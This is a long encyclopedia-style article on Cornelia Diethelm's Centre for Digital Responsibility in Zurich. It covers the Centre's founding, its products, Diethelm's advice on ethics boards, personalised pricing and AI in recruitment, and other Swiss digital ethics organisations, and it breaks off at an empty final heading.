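# The Centre for Digital Responsibility in Zurich: founding, aims and activities

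## How the Centre was founded and what it offers

The Centre for Digital Responsibility is a small think tank for digital ethics in Zurich. Cornelia Diethelm founded it in early 2018. It has sold a monthly trend report, held an annual conference and advised organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on their use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Diethelm has also taught digital ethics at the Hochschule für Wirtschaft Zürich (HWZ), a business school. Most of the public information about the Centre comes from Diethelm herself or from organisations that have worked with her, so the more flattering descriptions may be biased.

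Digital ethics is the study of which uses of data and digital technology are right, and which ones people should forgo because they conflict with accepted values. Diethelm and Sennhauser (2019), in *Digitale Ethik*, a white paper for HWZ, put the choice in nearly these terms and added that a society can also revise its values. Corporate digital responsibility is narrower: it means a company's voluntary commitments on data and digital technology that go beyond what the law requires. (The term and the Centre share the abbreviation CDR, which is a good reason to avoid it.)

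Data protection law sets the conditions under which an employer may use software to analyse the voices or faces of job applicants. In *Digital responsibility*, a guest article for Swiss Post, Diethelm (2019) treated compliance with that law as the first concern and then asked whether such analysis is wise at all. The Centre sells help with the second question.

Digital responsibility concerns far more companies than those in the technology industry. Ethos, a Swiss foundation that represents pension funds as shareholders, distinguished two layers of responsibility when it introduced a podcast with Diethelm. Every company that uses digital tools is responsible for how it uses them, which includes all large companies and almost all small ones. Companies that build such tools are also responsible for their design. Diethelm's own examples from 2019, such as a shop that sets a different price for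 each customer, come mostly from the first, much larger group.

### Founding and ownership

Diethelm studied politics, business administration and economics at the University of Bern and later earned two further master's degrees, in corporate communications and digital business. These details come from *Machine* (2019), a short profile with a video interview that the Zurich bank Vontobel published in a series on digital society. Neither Vontobel nor Swiss Post mentions an earlier employer in its profile of her, so her degrees are the only guide to her career before 2018. None of them is in philosophy or computer science. She came to the subject from management and communications, and the Centre's products are likewise for people who run organisations.

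Diethelm's published reasons date from a year or two after the founding, and they explain the subject's importance more than her decision to start a business. In *Digital Ethics*, an interview for the Swiss digital agency Unic, Surber (2020) asked her why such an old discipline was gaining importance. Diethelm answered that people had at first been amazed by what technologies such as AI made possible, and were only beginning to see that "not everything that's possible is also rational and desirable". In the Swiss Post article, she had compared the pursuit of data in many companies to a gold rush. She said that customers were promised lower costs and better service, but that a company could not assume customers would accept whatever it could build.

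She also thought there was demand. She told Surber she had been surprised by how interested companies, including their board members, were in ethical questions, and that awareness depended on the individuals in charge and had nothing to do with company size. This is a founder's impression of her own market, given without figures, but it helps explain the choice of products, since a firm with one interested director can buy a subscription or book a talk long before it is ready to create a digital ethics post.

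Surber introduced the Centre as an "independent think tank", while Vontobel described it as Diethelm's "own company". Both can be true, because a think tank is defined by its work and can be a foundation, an association or a private firm. Neither of them mentions donors, public grants or a supervisory board, or names anyone at the Centre besides Diethelm. The income they point to comes from customers, who subscribe to the report or pay for advice.

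The Centre is independent only in a limited sense. It has no visible parent organisation, such as a corporation, ministry or party, so nobody above Diethelm can tell her what to publish. But like any consultant, she depends on the organisations she advises, and may lose the next contract if she tells a client to abandon a profitable project. Nothing in the record suggests that fees have influenced her advice. Still, the term "independent think tank" could mislead readers into thinking the Centre is an endowed research institute whose funding doesn't depend on its conclusions.

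### The Trendradar

The Trendradar Digitale Ethik was the Centre's monthly subscription report on trends in digital ethics for companies and other organisations. The only public price comes from The Philanthropist, a Swiss magazine for charitable foundations, which offered its readers 40 percent off an annual subscription until 30 November 2019. The special price was 3,900 Swiss francs before value added tax. If that figure already includes the discount, the full price was 6,500 francs, or about 540 francs per issue, which few readers would pay unless they worked for an organisation with a budget for specialist information.

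The magazine printed the offer beneath an article on why charities should care about digital ethics. The article proposed four things for them to fund:

- free educational programmes, so that people could prepare for changes at work and in private life
- more diversity in technology, because voice assistants were reinforcing old clichés about gender and AI systems were discriminating
- civil society groups that could represent the public interest on matters such as data protection and electronic identity
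- efforts to align digitalisation with environmental goals

The article then urged charities to invest in their own "ethical compass" and in their employees' knowledge, on the grounds that charities have both the money and the independence to stand up to business. The subscription offer followed directly. The advice therefore led to a product from a private company that also had businesses as customers, which is a little awkward, though a charity that took the argument seriously would have needed to learn the subject somewhere.

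Neither Surber nor The Philanthropist describes an issue or gives the number of subscribers, so what subscribers got for their money is harder to establish. The article itself may indicate what the issues were like. It summarises reports from UNESCO, the AI Now Institute in New York, an advisory council to the German government and an international research initiative on sustainability in a sentence or two each, for readers with no technical background. A monthly report like that would save a manager a lot of reading, but whether it was worth 6,500 francs would depend on how much of the selection and commentary was Diethelm's own.

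### Shift

Diethelm has organised Shift, a conference on digital ethics that she was already describing as annual in January 2020. Two participants have written about what happened there in later years. Zahn (2022) wrote *Shift 2022* for the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation that awards a label to trustworthy digital services. He called Shift the leading Swiss conference on digital ethics, though he was writing as a partner who had contributed before.

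In 2022 the foundation ran a session with Swiss Insights, which has its own Data Fairness Label. That label guides teams while they develop a service, above all on how they collect and analyse data. The foundation's Digital Trust Label is for auditing a service that already exists. The presenters used the example of a bank that lets customers open an account online. While building the service, the bank uses the Data Fairness Label to consider which data it collects, how it analyses them and for what purpose. Once the service is live, the bank answers further questions based on the Digital Trust Label's criteria, and customers can see the answers.

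The audience pointed out that the public might take the Digital Trust Label as a "free pass" for the whole organisation, when it covers only a single service or part of one. Zahn accepted the point and wrote that the foundation should manage expectations better. That may be hard, because a bank with one certified service has little reason to correct customers who think the label covers the whole bank. The session was still useful to the foundation because it drew criticism from people who knew the field, and Zahn used his report to recruit experts for the committee that develops the label.

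The 2023 programme was broader. Sarah Degallier Rochat, a professor who works on the human side of digital change, attended the conference in Zurich and reported on it in SocietyByte's *Digital & AI Literacy as a Pillar of Digital Responsibility* (2023). Karin Lange of the insurer Mobiliar opened her talk by asking whether Switzerland was civilised. She listed practices tolerated in the digital world, including the unpunished spread of falsehoods and hatred and the unregulated use of AI, and she wanted more regulation.

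Markus Zimmer of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences spoke about deceptive designs, which are tricks on websites and in apps that lead people to buy or sign up for things they did not intend to. In a study he reported, people noticed the tricks, but noticing them did not change whether they intended to buy or recommend the product. Younger people seemed to lack the motivation to resist, while older people seemed to lack the skills. The law helps only to a limited extent because a design can manipulate people without quite deceiving them, which leaves prosecutors little basis for a case.

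This result is awkward for the Centre. Surber quotes Diethelm's argument that a company which considers the customer when it uses data builds trust and wins acceptance for its innovations. If customers see the manipulation and buy anyway, a company loses less by behaving badly than that argument implies, at least in the short run. The study covers one kind of misconduct and measures intentions, so it does not refute the business case for digital ethics, but it suggests that the case is weaker where people have resigned themselves to the practice. Diethelm deserves some credit for a programme that featured the finding.

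Other speakers discussed people's ability to decide for themselves. Anna-Lena König of the Risk Dialogue Foundation presented a workshop in which pupils and employees experience how bots, trolls and misinformation sway a debate. A study for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, had examined voice, speech and face recognition in three settings: detecting disease early, analysing emotions in marketing or job applications, and identifying bank customers by voice. People can formally refuse in each setting, but according to the study, they may not feel free to do so when the other side has more power, as an employer does over an applicant.

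Diethelm's own contribution was about people analytics, the analysis of data on employees to guide decisions about them. She argued that corporate culture matters most, and pointed out that Amazon and Swiss Post both work in logistics but use such analysis quite differently. An employer should tell its staff what the technology is for, who benefits from it and which values govern its use. Lange added that all employees, not a single committee, keep a company to its ethical code, so the company has to train them to understand it. Finally, Matthias Narr of Ethos gave the investors' view and presented scores for the digital responsibility of Swiss companies.

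Shift had a good mix of insurers, academics, foundations and investors, and attendees would have heard empirical results as well as appeals. Neither Zahn nor SocietyByte mentions a ticket price or a sponsor, so it is less clear how the conference was funded.

### Consulting and talks

The Centre does the rest of its work on request. In the interview with Surber, Diethelm listed projects, presentations, expertise and consulting for companies and organisations in the German-speaking countries, and Swiss Post described her focus similarly. Customers presumably pay a fee for each engagement, though Diethelm has given no rates.

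The published descriptions of this work name no company or public body as a client. Swiss Post printed her article and announced her as a speaker at Connecta Bern 2019, an event on digital business, and she later used Swiss Post as an example at Shift. Vontobel and Unic both published interviews with her. These links are not evidence that any of the three organisations was a consulting client.

Confidentiality is normal in consulting, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a project that raised ethical doubts. But secrecy makes it harder to tell whether advice on digital ethics works. The best evidence would be a project that a client changed or dropped because of the advice, and the Centre has made no such case public.

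### Teaching at HWZ

Diethelm teaches for HWZ rather than the Centre, although her profiles tend to mention the two together. The school runs a part-time course, the CAS Digital Ethics HWZ. (A CAS, or Certificate of Advanced Studies, is a short Swiss qualification for people already in work.) HWZ sets the admission rules, enrols participants and awards the certificate. In an undated factsheet, HWZ lists Diethelm as course leader and does not mention the Centre.

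The course ran for one semester, from February to June, with 18 days of classes on Fridays and Saturdays near Zurich's main station, so that participants could keep a full-time job. It carried 15 ECTS credits, the European measure of study time. At the usual 25 to 30 hours per credit, that is around 400 hours of work, most of it outside the classroom. Applicants needed a degree and two years of relevant experience after graduating, though the school could admit people with equivalent qualifications case by case. To pass, participants wrote a thesis, reflected on it and took an oral examination. Those admitted to the school's master's programme in digital business could count the course towards it.

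HWZ designed all this for decision-makers, project leaders and staff units that deal with digitalisation at a strategic level. They were to learn to spot ethical problems in the use of new technologies, work out solutions and apply them in their own companies. The school offered a separate seminar on digital ethics, for which Diethelm was responsible, according to her interview with Surber.

The factsheet for the digital ethics course doesn't list a fee. eduwo's *CAS Strategisches Kommunikationsmanagement mit KI HWZ*, an entry on a Swiss course comparison site, lists a fee of 9,400 francs for another HWZ certificate with 15 credits and 16 days of teaching. The digital ethics course probably costs roughly the same. The fee goes to HWZ, and any payment to Diethelm is between her and the school.

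One graduate, Christine Jauch, ended up working on a subject far from the syllabus. In HWZ's *From the CAS thesis to a pilot project against bullying* (2026), Jauch, who had worked in marketing and management, explains that she began with the ethics of social media and moved on to cyberbullying. She first wanted to build an AI assistant that children could turn to for help, but she lacked the resources. After talking to teachers and psychologists, she designed a classroom workshop and tried it out with a year 6 class. By September 2026 she was looking for someone to fund it.

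Jauch says the course taught her to look at complex problems from an ethical perspective and to distrust quick solutions, and that the pilot would not have happened without HWZ. Schools choose their happiest graduates for such interviews, so we can learn little from this one about the average participant. Her change of plan is still interesting because she had studied the ethics of technology, yet the reason she gives for moving from a chatbot to flipcharts is mostly practical.

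### The position in 2026

In 2026 Diethelm also appeared under another company's name. HR Festival's *Cornelia Diethelm*, a speaker page for a Swiss trade event on personnel management, lists her as owner and managing director of Shifting Society AG, a company limited by shares. On 25 March she took part in a live podcast there on a subject the Centre has always dealt with. HR Festival's *Discrimination, Black Box, False Promises* announced a discussion of what can go wrong when personnel departments bring AI into recruitment and assessment: unfair treatment, decisions that nobody can explain, and suppliers who promise more than they deliver. Neither the speaker page nor the announcement mentions the Centre.

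It is unclear how the Centre and Shifting Society AG are connected. Shifting Society AG could be the legal entity behind the Centre, its successor or a separate business. They are probably linked, since the company's name echoes Shift and their subjects overlap. If the company is the legal entity behind the Centre, that would fit Vontobel's description of the Centre as Diethelm's own company. None of the organisations that have introduced Diethelm under either name explains the connection.

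In October 2026 the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche introduced Diethelm as the Centre's founder and a lecturer at HWZ in *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* (2026). This shows that the Centre's name still carries weight with a trade audience, but it leaves open how active the Centre is, since a founder keeps that title for life. The last dated mention of the Trendradar is in Surber's interview of January 2020, and the last dated account of the Shift conference is SocietyByte's report from May 2023. Either may have continued without publicity, but conference organisers usually want publicity, so three years without a dated account make it doubtful that Shift still takes place every year.

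There is better evidence that the HWZ course is still running, since the school was promoting it in September 2026. It is less clear who leads it. HWZ does not name a course leader in the interview with Jauch, and Netzwoche calls Diethelm a "Dozentin", or lecturer. In 2019, Swiss Post described her as both course leader and lecturer. She may have handed over the leadership and kept some of the teaching, or a journalist may just have shortened her title for the caption.

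## What Diethelm advises companies and public authorities to do

Diethelm's fullest public statement of her views is the white paper on digital ethics she wrote in 2019 with Peter Sennhauser of the firm Swissreporter. Although HWZ published it rather than the Centre, it is the best guide to what she would tell a client, because the Trendradar went to paying subscribers and the consulting is private.

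### The white paper

For any digital technology, Diethelm and Sennhauser ask what benefits and side effects it brings, what risks it carries, and how it changes the way people see themselves. The last question is the least familiar. One of their examples is a Japanese man who held a wedding with a hologram of a cartoon singer, which harmed nobody but clashes with most people's idea of marriage. They think such questions have become urgent because change is so fast. Earlier generations adapted slowly to farming or factory work, whereas anyone with a clever idea can now try it out on the public immediately.

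To judge a case, they borrow eight values from a study of big data by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences:

- protection of privacy
- non-discrimination
- informational self-determination, meaning that people decide who may use data about them
- control of one's own digital identity
- contextual integrity, meaning that information given in one setting should not turn up in another where it does not belong
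- property rights and copyright
- solidarity
- transparency

A value such as solidarity can outweigh accurate data. Women are safer drivers than men, according to the paper, so an insurer could justify charging them less for liability cover. The European Court of Justice nevertheless banned premiums that differ by sex, and Diethelm and Sennhauser present the ruling as putting solidarity ahead of the facts about risk.

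They then give separate advice to government, companies and private individuals. Government should:

- appoint a federal commission on digital ethics to advise the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, and to follow developments abroad, especially in the EU
- draw up ethical principles for federal, cantonal and local authorities, for use in sensitive areas such as security, health and education
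- give data protection commissioners more responsibility, powers and resources
- offer training to politicians
- fund independent civil society groups, so that non-commercial interests get a proper hearing

It is unclear whether the Federal Council ever created the commission. In 2020, Diethelm named two German commissions and no Swiss one as examples of politicians drawing on outside experts, so the Council had probably not created it by then.

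Diethelm's longest list of recommendations is for private individuals. They should study notices from companies and authorities and say no where necessary, check their privacy settings regularly, and be cautious about linking one program to another. They should also improve their digital skills, take their questions to companies and authorities, and support civil society groups.

The advice to read more carefully is the weakest part of the paper, because it is unlikely to change how people behave. A few pages earlier, Diethelm and Sennhauser admit that people click privacy notices away because they lack time and interest. They also report that when PostFinance and Swisscom made voiceprints of everyone who called customer service, only 8 percent of customers opted out.

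### Individual prices

Personalised pricing shows how the values apply in practice. In the white paper's example, an airline quotes a traveller a higher fare because its system has detected an expensive computer and visits to several luxury hotel websites. The traveller probably never knowingly agreed to this use of the data (informational self-determination), and the airline is using data from a hotel search to price a flight (contextual integrity). The traveller also cannot see why the fare is high (transparency), and the next customer may pay less because the system classifies them as poorer (non-discrimination).

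In her article for Swiss Post, Diethelm called it "especially questionable" to hide cheap offers from wealthy customers altogether, or to charge an extortionate price to someone who needs a product urgently. She found it acceptable to charge more for a day pass in good weather, because the reason is understandable and most people do not mind.

The weather is the same for everyone, and anyone who finds the pass too expensive can come back on a cloudy day. But customers who never see a cheaper offer cannot choose it, and they don't know they have reason to complain. Diethelm and Sennhauser make a similar point about a strawberry tart that a supermarket sells at half price on the evening it expires. They cite an HWZ study which found that customers would accept changing prices if they knew how they were set.

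Diethelm says she objects to individual prices because they serve only to maximise profit at the customer's expense. That can't be the whole explanation, since an operator who charges more on sunny days is presumably after profit too. Some prices that depend on the buyer, such as student discounts, bother hardly anyone. One could even defend charging the rich more as solidarity, if the extra money made things cheaper for the poor. Her examples differ in how open the pricing is and how much choice customers have. Companies can therefore test a price by asking whether customers would still accept it if they could see how the company had calculated it.

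### Welfare decisions in Trelleborg

Public authorities can also make decisions in ways that the people affected cannot see. According to Diethelm and Sennhauser, an algorithm had decided since 2017 who received social assistance in the Swedish town of Trelleborg. It compared applicants' details with other records, such as the tax register. The authorities considered it a complete success because they had cut the staff from eleven to three and the number of recipients had fallen markedly.

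AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that had surveyed such systems across Europe, reported that residents did not know a machine was deciding. The white paper adds, citing the magazine Politico, that EU data protection law prohibits purely automated decisions with legal consequences. (The prohibition has exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises.)

Both measures of success are measures of savings. A fall in the number of recipients could mean that more people had found work or that the system was turning away people who needed help, and the figures don't show which.

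Diethelm and Sennhauser grant that software can apply criteria evenly, without a caseworker's likes and dislikes. But they worry that exceptions are common in life and that a rule that ignores them soon produces injustice. This is a serious concern in welfare, where applicants are often in unusual circumstances. They also stress that nobody can trust a decision without knowing how it was made, and point to new approaches that require an AI system to document every step.

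Secrecy was also a problem in Zurich. Since 2015, the city police had used software called Precobs to predict burglaries, and neither they nor the manufacturer would disclose the data behind it. The principles the paper recommends for public authorities would presumably cover both systems, although its examples of sensitive areas do not include welfare.

### Building ethics into a company

The white paper recommends that companies write a data strategy that states what they will deliberately not do, make someone responsible for digital ethics, and train their staff. It also recommends that they consult an independent ethics board on larger projects and current cases, and have outsiders test whether customers accept a digital innovation. Diethelm earns money from training and advice and so benefits from some of these recommendations, but that doesn't make them wrong.

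The data strategy is the most practical of the five. If a retailer promises not to base prices on a customer's estimated income, its employees can check whether it keeps that promise, whereas listing "fairness" among its values commits it to very little.

Diethelm told Surber that a company also needs a culture in which people can discuss sensitive topics. By 2026 she considered knowledge more important than ever, among both managers and other staff. She told Netzwoche that people who don't understand the basics of AI trust its results too much or use it where it isn't appropriate. Her advice now starts with deciding which problem an AI system should solve. She said AI cannot make up for a lack of resources in schools and health care or remove people's need for companionship.

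### The case for ethics boards

Diethelm argued for ethics boards in a chapter of the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a collection of 48 essays on corporate responsibility in the digital age. (The note on her there also helps to explain how the Centre and Shifting Society AG are connected. It presents building up the Centre as part of her work as founder of the company, so the two are probably not separate businesses.)

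An ethics board is a panel that advises an organisation on ethically sensitive projects. Such boards usually have outside members, but most of those in Diethelm's chapter were internal. The idea usually came from staff in compliance, data protection, data management or innovation who were caught in a conflict between the marketing department, which wants to know as much as possible about customers, and the data protection officer, who wants to protect the company's reputation. Employees want someone to settle such disputes quickly and consistently. A company also knows far more about its technology than customers, officials or politicians do, so it can't count on outsiders to spot the problems.

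Diethelm's most detailed example is the telecoms company Swisscom, which in 2019 adopted six values for handling data. When a project raises ethical doubts, the team has to show at a hearing before a board how it has respected those values. The board's members then withdraw to discuss the case. Every member must vote, the individual votes stay secret, and the team hears the recommendation immediately. If the team refuses to follow it, the executive management decides.

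The insurer Mobiliar chose a softer approach to suit its decentralised culture. The 13 members of its Data Board advise project teams and rely on personal contact and persuasion. For this reason, Diethelm warns companies against copying each other's boards.

She also thinks ethics can be profitable. Avanade, a joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture, turned down questionable assignments and won new customers after it began to talk openly about digital ethics. She cites an estimate that this added 5 to 10 percent to its Swiss revenue in 2018. She doesn't say how the estimate was made, and it is hard to know which customers would have come anyway.

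Diethelm recommended an internal board, ideally with an external one alongside it. She thought internal boards had a serious weakness, which was that their members follow the most senior person and will not defend an opinion that could damage their careers. In her view, outsiders are freer to disagree, bring methods the company may lack, and are more believable than a company that judges itself. She expected external boards to become more common.

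In 2020, few companies had independent panels that assessed individual digital projects. SAP and Microsoft had external panels on AI, but those did not review single projects. Novartis was an exception, with a self-governing network of more than 30 doctors, bioethicists, patient advocates and other specialists. They advised, for example, on whether a patient with no other options should get a drug that was close to approval. The network is a good model, but it grew out of medical ethics and was only beginning to deal with questions about data. In ordinary digital projects, the people who saw the details were mostly employees rather than independent advisers.

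### Ethics washing and the limits of principles

A company that mainly wants to look good may prefer a board that can't stop anything. Setting up such a board is one form of ethics washing, which means publicly professing ethical principles without changing practice. In Diethelm's examples, Swisscom's management has the last word, and the boards at Mobiliar, SAP and Novartis only advise. The chief executive chairs Avanade's council, which gives it power but little independence.

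Most companies also said little or nothing in public about their boards. Diethelm found this understandable while they were still learning, though she thought more openness would help restore trust in business. Outsiders cannot tell whether a board changes projects or approves everything until companies publish what their boards decide.

Another chapter of the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume, by Angelika Pauer and two colleagues at the consultancy PwC, suggests how wide the gap may be. In a PwC survey, more than 60 percent of companies had guidelines on digital ethics, but just over a quarter considered it when setting their direction. If the two figures cover the same group of companies, which they may not, many had guidelines that made no difference to their plans.

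Diethelm told Surber that ethics washing destroys the trust on which new technology depends. To prevent it, she recommends putting guidelines into practice quickly, with credible decision-makers and well-trained employees. Swisscom's procedure partly does this, because a team that rejects the board's advice has to defend its decision to top management, but it helps much less when top management wants the project.

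Robert Ranisch and Lisa Schöttl, two ethicists writing in the same volume, doubt that principles can guide decisions. They cite a count of 84 sets of AI guidelines, of which 73 mention transparency and 68 mention justice and fairness. But people can't tell from a principle alone whether it covers a particular case, or which principle should take priority when two conflict. A further rule for settling this would itself need a rule for applying it, and so on without end.

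They contrast this with medical ethics, which uses only four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, care for the patient, and justice. When a patient refuses life-prolonging treatment, autonomy conflicts with care. Hospitals handle such cases through trained judgement, accepted procedures and ethics committees, and a longer list of principles would not help them.

The objection also applies to the white paper's eight values. Diethelm and Sennhauser ask whether people should give up their privacy if pooling everyone's health data would defeat cancer, and the values don't settle the question. They concede that ethics can supply only principles and that a few rules will not fit such a complex world. They propose a broad public debate, which is sensible for a country but of little use to a project manager whose project launches next month.

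An ethics board better answers Ranisch and Schöttl's criticism, though Diethelm did not write her chapter as a reply to them. It gives a company a procedure for deciding cases, which they think digital ethics lacks. They also want independent panels, but they are stricter than Diethelm. They want binding limits on what companies may do, and panel members who have no conflicts of interest. In medical research, the person who runs a trial does not carry out its ethical review. Most of the boards Diethelm describes would fail that standard of independence, as her own remarks about careers and hierarchy imply.

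### Voluntary commitments and regulation

Diethelm sees a role for the law but has more faith in voluntary commitments. She told Surber that they work much faster against unethical practices and are more efficient in many areas, but that regulation naturally follows if companies abuse them for ethics washing. The white paper gives the state a larger role. It says that the market alone cannot solve every problem, but also asks lawmakers not to stifle innovations that improve people's lives.

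Diethelm is right that voluntary change is faster, because a company can drop a practice within a week and a law takes years. But the companies that behave worst have the least reason to make commitments, and customers put little pressure on them if only 8 percent object to having their voices analysed.

Diethelm gives the example of Swiss schools that wanted cheap standard products from Google, Apple and Microsoft, although the products' data protection did not meet Swiss requirements. After long negotiations, the companies agreed to follow Swiss law when schools used their products. Diethelm uses this example to show that companies can win customers through ethical behaviour. It supports regulation at least as well, because the companies gave way to an existing law and a determined buyer.

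Later evidence on voluntary commitments is not encouraging. Ethos (2024), the shareholder foundation on whose board Diethelm sat in 2020, called the picture in Swiss companies "rather disappointing" behind the marketing promises. In November 2026 the theologian Peter Kirchschläger criticised ethics washing by multinational technology companies and the lack of regulation based on human rights, the Catholic news agency Kathpress reported in *Ethiker Kirchschläger*.

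Diethelm had conceded part of this a month earlier, when she told Netzwoche that people can write fine documents quickly but often don't take the time to assess a new use of AI from every side. She wanted companies to build up their own knowledge and adopt an ethical guideline for AI, much as she had recommended in 2019.

### AI in recruitment and staff assessment

Diethelm told Netzwoche that the lack of care was showing in two areas. Customers were getting wrong answers, she said, and hiring processes were screening out well-qualified people.

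The white paper describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. Amazon built software to assess job applicants and trained it on data about several hundred thousand employees, most of them men. The software therefore treated female attributes as a disadvantage, and Amazon had to drop it. A rejected applicant has little chance of discovering such a fault. The employer also loses good candidates, so even a company with no interest in ethics has a reason to check its software.

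Diethelm does not treat human recruiters as a fair alternative. The announcement of her March 2026 podcast by HR Festival lists both "digital and analog" discrimination among the dangers, and gives personnel departments a key role in countering them. In effect, she accepts that an employer may use such tools if it has examined what they are for and whether they work as promised, and people remain responsible for the result and any damage.

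She is less specific about how an employer would find out that its software was rejecting the wrong people. Experienced recruiters could review a sample of the rejected applications, though this would take time that she says companies are not spending.

### Advanced AI

The white paper barely discusses AI that escapes human control. Diethelm and Sennhauser mention *Westworld*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* when they discuss whether anyone could punish a robot, and add that the upheavals in these films are fortunately still many decades away. Many people thought so in 2019, but that assumption is much less safe in 2026, when some prominent AI researchers warn that people could lose control of advanced systems within a few years.

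The paper treats autonomous weapons as an urgent problem. It describes cheap drones that could recognise a face and kill without a human decision, and predicts that arms companies will work hard on such weapons unless the public objects. The danger it describes comes from the people who build and use the weapons.

Diethelm does not appear to have addressed loss of control directly since then. In October 2026 she told Netzwoche that public debate was now mostly about changes to jobs, the risk of handing our judgement to machines, and the safe use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The last of these topics is close to loss of control. But she added that she still sees AI as a technology whose use people have to decide on, while the researchers who worry about losing control doubt that people will always be able to decide.

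## The Centre's place among Swiss digital ethics organisations

In 2019 Vontobel credited Diethelm with starting "the first Swiss think tank for digital ethics". The claim is probably right if read narrowly, but other Swiss organisations were already working on the subject when she began.

### Was the Centre the first?

The oldest of these organisations is Digitale Gesellschaft, an association that campaigns on digital rights. Its active members have met every six months since 2011, according to its *Digitalfonds 2025* (2025). It is the largest membership organisation in its field in German-speaking Switzerland, with about 50 expert groups and an office with the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff. It is a civil society group rather than a think tank, so it doesn't really contradict the claim.

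More than 300 people attended the launch of the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative in September 2016, and the University Council formally founded it in May 2017 after a pilot phase. The timeline in the Initiative's *History & Impact* includes a white paper on digital ethics from November 2017, shortly before Diethelm founded the Centre. The paper covers how to judge the ethics of autonomous robots in the military, the police and disaster control.

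But the university's initiative covers digital society as a whole. It did not found its Digital Ethics Lab until 2019, or its Strategy Lab, which it calls its own think tank, until 2021. The Strategy Lab takes up one topic a year.

The Swiss Digital Initiative, the Geneva foundation behind the Digital Trust Label, was officially founded at Davos in January 2020, after the Centre. It grew out of a summit in September 2019 that the association digitalswitzerland organised under the patronage of Ueli Maurer, then president of Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Launch of Geneva foundation to promote ethics in digital world* lists managers from Microsoft, Huawei, Google, Nestlé, Roche and Credit Suisse among those at the summit.

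The Centre was the first of these four organisations to present itself as a think tank for digital ethics alone. Vontobel offers no evidence that it was the first in the country, and Surber called it only "an independent think tank". A better check is the overview of all Swiss initiatives on digitalisation that the university's initiative and the Collegium Helveticum, a Zurich research institute, published in 2017. If it lists another think tank for digital ethics, the claim is wrong.

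The Centre was small despite being first. The Digital Society Initiative's *Digital Ethics Lab* (2020) puts the number of researchers in its ethics community at about 30 in early 2020, when Diethelm was the only person publicly associated with the Centre.

### Who produces what, and who pays

The University of Zurich pays for most of its initiative's academic posts, so the researchers in those posts don't depend on clients for their salaries. In 2018 the university decided to fund 18 new professorships on digital change, and 34 such posts were filled by the end of 2025. The initiative produces research and teaches students and members of parliament.

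Zurich also has a newer centre with a similar purpose. *Launch of the Swiss Center for Responsible AI* (2025), from DIZH, a digital programme of the Zurich universities, announced a centre that connects research, industry and politics. The centre's opening event was about closing the gap between theory and practice, roughly what Diethelm set out to do in 2018.

The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) offers the closest match to the Centre's consulting. BFH's *What we do* lists keynote speeches on digital responsibility, workshops for companies and associations, and a "check-up". A company that wants a speaker or a workshop can therefore go to a public university instead. Diethelm's advantage would have to be her experience with boards and managers, or that clients like working with her.

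Digitale Gesellschaft takes the side of citizens against companies and the state, which none of the other organisations is well placed to do. Judging by its own description, it has no consulting clients whom it might offend. It is also the kind of group that Diethelm and Sennhauser wanted the government to fund.

The Centre earns its income from subscriptions, events and advice, so it has a reason to be useful to managers and does not have to wait for a grant. The drawback is that much of its work is available only to the people who paid for it, whereas most of what the university and the Geneva foundation produce is public.

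### The Digital Trust Label

The Digital Trust Label certifies a single digital service, such as an app or an online form. An external auditor checks the service against 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Our Work* explains that an expert group led by EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, drew up the criteria. A service that passes receives the label, which gives users information about the service in plain language. *Building a digital ethics foundation and the Digital Trust Label* (Paeffgen, 2022) compares the label to an organic food label combined with a table of nutrition facts.

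Niniane Paeffgen, who ran the foundation for its first three years, acknowledges that a label is hard to establish, because users have to know it before they can demand it, and companies will adopt it only if users want it. She thought that making a label widely known could take decades and a large marketing budget, but the foundation had very little money and few staff. EPFL was its main partner, and the Mercator foundation supported the involvement of civil society.

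Early uptake was decent for a new scheme. Swiss Re and Swisscom received the first labels in January 2022. By May, according to *WEF 2022* (Zahn 2022), five Swiss companies had the label and fourteen more had committed to getting it that year. In October, Paeffgen named six companies that were using it. Her list may not have been complete, but if it was, most of the fourteen still did not have the label.

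In January 2025 the foundation handed the label to SGS, the inspection company that had long audited services for it. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) says the foundation had first tested the scheme in the market and updated the standard for AI. A large auditor can probably maintain a label more easily than a small charity. But SGS now controls the standard. If it also continues to carry out the audits, it has a commercial interest in customers passing, and there is no longer a separate owner to provide some protection against that.

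The foundation also offers a free starter kit on corporate digital responsibility, which it published in September 2022 with IMD, a business school in Lausanne. The kit explains the subject, sets out common problems and shows how other organisations have dealt with them. Zahn (2022), in *Launch of the SDI and IMD Corporate Digital Responsibility Starter Kit*, names the six companies whose staff the developers interviewed: Deutsche Telekom, Mobiliar, Merck, Swiss Re, UBS and Weleda. The kit is meant for organisations of any size, so a small firm that couldn't afford the Trendradar could start there. People hire consultants for advice on particular projects, which the kit can't provide.

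### Codes and data fairness

The Data Innovation Alliance, a Swiss network for data-based business, takes a different approach. Companies use its Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation as a statement of values for their own projects. SocietyByte reported that at Shift 2023, Diethelm named the code as an example of guidelines employers could adopt for analysing data about their staff.

The staff then have to make the code work, as Karin Lange of Mobiliar argued at the same conference. A code is cheaper than an audit and can cover everything a company does with data, while the label covers one service. But customers get no outside confirmation that the company follows the code, and an employee who notices a breach may have good reasons to keep quiet.

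Businesses were at least willing to discuss such codes in public. *Ethik und Datenwirtschaft* (2022), an invitation from economiesuisse, the main Swiss business federation, announced an event with the alliance and the university's initiative. Speakers from Nestlé, Google and Roche were to present cases from marketing, personnel management and personalised products, and a manager from IBM Switzerland was to speak on how important a code is.

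Swiss Insights, whose Data Fairness Label applies while a team is still developing a service, has also moved into events. Its *Data Fairness FORUM* (2025) advertised a free meeting in Zurich on 2 September 2025 as a platform for discussing digital ethics in Switzerland. That purpose is very close to Shift's, and paid conferences on the subject now have to compete with a free one.

### Links with the Centre

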